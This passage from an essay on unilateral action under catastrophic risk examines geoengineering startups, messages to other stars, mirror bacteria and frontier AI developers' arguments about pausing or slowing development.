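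The company has taken some of the earlier steps. It published its requirements so that others could criticise them, and in May 2026 it disclosed that its particles consist of silica and calcium carbonate. Academics at Leeds are modelling the particles' effects, according to the university's *Scientific advisory for Solar Radiation Modification*. But critics in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* object that the company wrote its own rules and that nobody independent checks whether it follows them. SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* reports that, after the disclosure, Visioni accused the company of "glossy overconfidence", and the physicist David Keith said that unknown dangers were certainly greater for its particles than for sulphates, which scientists have studied for decades. Details of the company's outdoor work are also scarce.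 E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* describes its plan to draw stratospheric air into an aircraft and test particles there without dispersing them.

Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, answers that it would be "irresponsible not to do the work now", because governments may need the technology within a decade and it should be finished by then (quoted in Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*). This is a good defence of research. He has also pledged not to deploy the particles without governments' approval. But according to E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, the company's leaders have said they would wait for "a national government" to decide. The twentieth state is a single willing government, so this pledge would not prevent the unilateralist's curse.

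A government that acted alone might still face opposition it could not ignore. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper by Stardust researchers, proposes traceable particles and shared measurements, so that any state could check who had released what. That would help states enforce a moratorium or manage a release, but they would first have to agree on which to do.

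### Messages to other stars

In November 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a three-minute message towards M13, a cluster of stars about 25,000 light-years away. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that it was dangerous to reveal our existence. Later senders have chosen nearer targets. In 2008 a transmitter in Crimea sent 501 messages, which users of a social network had helped choose, towards the planet Gliese 581c, where they should arrive in 2029. In 2017 METI International (short for "messaging extraterrestrial intelligence") helped send music and a mathematics lesson from Norway to a planet some 12 light-years away. The earliest possible reply would reach us in about 2042.

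Anyone who can borrow or hire a powerful enough transmitter can send a message to another civilisation. The best-known norm is a declaration on what scientists should do if they detect a signal from one, which the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 1989 and revised in 2010. Signatories to the revised version promise not to reply without first seeking the guidance and consent of a broadly representative body, such as the United Nations. The promise binds only signatories, and only after a confirmed detection, so an astronomer who has detected nothing can send a first message without breaking it. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work on a new version, but that too is mainly about what happens after a detection.

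Some scientists wanted a wider rule. David Grinspoon's *Who Speaks for Earth?* (2007) describes how members of the academy's study group disagreed about whether to ask for international consultation before any deliberate message. Two of them, Michael Michaud and John Billingham, resigned when the group dropped the idea. In 2015 Elon Musk and a number of scientists signed a statement that no one should send a message before a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion. METI International sent a message in 2017 without one. Many people in the field support this norm, but the people it was supposed to restrain never accepted it.

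The senders' main answer is that Earth is already detectable. Douglas Vakoch, the president of METI International, argues in *In Defence of METI* (2016) that any civilisation able to travel here and harm us could already pick up our accidental radio signals. This argument has some merit. Sheikh and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Earth Detecting Earth* how far away a civilisation with our own instruments could detect us. The radar beams that astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids would be detectable from up to 12,000 light-years away, but mobile network signals from only about four.

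However, a radar beam is narrow and at any moment misses nearly every star. Astronomers point it at asteroids, and it reaches another planetary system only by luck, whereas a deliberate message goes to a chosen star, sometimes repeatedly, in a form meant to attract attention. The argument also weakens the case for sending a message, because there is little reason to send one if it makes no difference to whether anyone notices us. Vakoch can reply that the message adds an invitation, since others may know we exist and be waiting for us to speak. But then the message could change what they do, and the senders have to show that the change is likely to be for the better.

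Nobody can show that, or the opposite. We know of no other civilisation, so there is no base rate, and we can't tell whether the expected value is positive or negative. Optimists think that any society old enough to answer has probably learned to live peacefully, while pessimists point to what happened to peoples discovered by better-armed strangers. Rechecking the argument or asking a second team will hardly help, because both teams would be guessing about the motives of beings nobody has met.

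The advice to wait is much easier to apply here. A message to M13 takes 25,000 years to arrive, so ten years of consultation would lengthen its journey by 0.04 per cent. For the 2017 message, the same delay would have been a loss to people who hoped to hear the answer in their lifetimes, but it would not have killed anyone. Nobody can recall a message once it is sent, because nothing can overtake a signal travelling at the speed of light. A party can therefore see that it should ask first without estimating the danger.

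It is less obvious whom to ask. A United Nations vote would have more authority than a meeting of astronomers, but some governments would presumably refuse whatever the arguments, and a unanimity rule would let any one of them block a message. Senders can fairly complain if having to consult the world first means they can never send anything. Their complaint would be stronger if they had submitted a specific message to an international body and waited for an answer.

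### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. For each of its main building blocks, life on Earth consistently uses the same one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has created one, but some laboratories were working towards it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024), with a technical report of about 300 pages. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and that the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to feed on it. It could then spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They wrote that unless compelling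 evidence showed mirror bacteria would be safe, nobody should create them and funders should refuse to pay for attempts.

Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up that goal. This makes the warning more credible because, unlike the physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider, she and several of her co-authors were arguing against work that they or their colleagues had hoped to do. It doesn't prove them right, because people who have just discovered a frightening possibility can exaggerate it. The group was also large and varied, with immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists who supplied some of the expertise that was scarce at Asilomar in 1975.

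The norm has spread since then, though it is still a recommendation. Scientists discussed it in February 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. The parties started earlier than in the other three cases. They discussed the rule before anyone could break it or had a nearly finished project to defend.

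Skeptics point out that the warning depends on a long argument about an organism that doesn't exist. A mirror bacterium might grow too poorly in nature to do much harm, since most of the available food would have the wrong form. The group considered this and concluded that some mirror bacteria could probably find enough to live on, but no one can test that conclusion safely.

However, the possible harm is much greater than the possible benefit. Even if the warning had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, creating the bacterium would be a bad bet unless the benefits of a harmless one were greater than one ninety-ninth of the harm done by a dangerous one. The benefits look much smaller than that. Chemists are interested in mirror molecules mainly because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make them useful as drugs. They can make these molecules without making a living cell, and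 the 38 scientists want that work to continue.

The main dispute is about where to stop. A ban on only the finished organism would let researchers complete every stage but the last, and a single laboratory could then finish the job. A ban that started at a much earlier stage would block useful chemistry, and patients who might have benefited could reasonably object. The scientists can use the earlier steps to work out who should help draw the line, and that they should draw it before anyone comes near it. Those steps don't settle where the line belongs, because that depends on how much each intermediate result would help someone determined to go further.

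Publishing the warning was also risky, because a detailed account of a possible catastrophe may interest the wrong people, and any member of the group could have drawn attention to the danger alone. Unlike Joseph Rotblat in 1939, the group could at least discuss the matter privately before publishing. They judged that researchers who did not know about the danger were more likely to cause it, and a norm those researchers had never heard of would not have stopped them. Even now that the norm is public, it may not stop a government that works in secret.

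### Frontier AI

The developers of the most capable AI systems have been unusually frank about the danger. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in *Machine Intelligence, Part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". That includes outcomes other than extinction, and the number is a personal judgment, but it is 250,000 times the figure that the twentieth state's scientists gave for their release. Since these developers don't claim that the risk is tiny, their decision to go ahead needs another explanation.

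Their usual explanation is the replaceability argument. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) describes the company's strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Anthropic also concedes there that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be doing this differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called it untenable to stop or even substantially slow the technology. He argued that if one company stopped, others would continue, and if all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

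The prediction that others would continue is well supported. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none of the leading developers did so. But the argument also requires evidence that a careful developer's presence makes the others safer. George the chemist would keep a keener colleague out by taking the only job, whereas an AI company that builds a frontier model doesn't stop others from building one and may even speed them up.

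Defenders answer that such a company can do safety research on the most capable models and set standards that others copy. There is some evidence for this. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published frameworks with a similar structure. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk within those limits. This promise is the closest thing the field has to a shared norm. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them, so the company with the most favourable opinion of its own model will be the first to go ahead.

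Competition can also change how a careful company behaves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This follows from the replaceability argument, since a pause may achieve very little if other companies are about to overtake the one that pauses. Yet if every developer adopted the same condition, none of them would pause in a close race. Rivals and governments could also hold the company to its old pledge. Other developers have less reason to make a commitment if Anthropic abandons its own when it becomes hard to keep.

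By September, Amodei was arguing for a joint answer. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months after a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could help with two of the earlier questions, because people without a stake would look for flaws in the safety argument and could compare different companies' estimates. Whether they do will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on who pays them. The other two proposals need agreement from parties who have not given it, including companies that think they would gain by refusing.

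The public has had little say in any of this. In October 2025 another Future of Life Institute statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. This would apply the all-affected principle more directly than anything the companies have offered. It would also block the technology indefinitely if agreement never came, which the ban's opponents regard as the main danger.

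There are serious arguments against slowing down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, which gives institutions time to adapt. They think that trying to confine it to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the unilateralist's curse, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people already die of age and disease, and that superintelligence might save many of them. He compares developing it, from the point of view of people now alive, to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness, though he also sees value in a short pause near the end.

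About 60 million people die each year. If we generously assume that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Even leaving out future generations, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is anywhere near Amodei's figure could easily believe that a year of work by the whole industry would reduce it by that much. A year's pause by one company, while the others carried on, might not reduce the danger at all.

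The operation also requires the patient's consent. Some dying people would gladly accept a large risk for a chance of a cure, but a healthy twenty-year-old might prefer to wait, and one company would be choosing for both.

### How the cases differ

The Canadian iron release is the easiest to judge. It was covered by a rule that most seafaring countries had accepted, and the company could have asked for an assessment through an existing international body. The company's defence depended on the exception for legitimate research, and a party that wants to use an exception should not be the only one to decide whether it qualifies.

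Make Sunsets is harder to judge, because its releases are too small for most of the steps to apply. Releasing 0.1 tons of gas poses no risk of disaster for a second team to check, and the particles fall out of the air within a few years. The objection is to the company's claim that it may begin without asking permission, and how serious that is depends on whether the launches stay small. Stardust has a fuller safety case and says it will wait for permission, but governments have no joint procedure for giving it.

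There is no accepted norm or procedure for sending messages to the stars. Armstrong observes that theory matters more where past experience is less useful, but here we can't even tell from theory whether contact would be good or bad. Mirror biology has a clear norm that nobody can yet break, so the difficulties are deciding exactly which research it forbids and monitoring people who work in secret.

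For AI, the steps strongly support a joint slowdown if the developers' own estimates of the risk are roughly right, and they show that "somebody else would do it anyway" is a weak argument. They don't settle whether a single careful company should stop while the others continue. That depends on whether its work makes its rivals safer or only speeds them up, and most of the people best placed to know are employed by the AI companies themselves.
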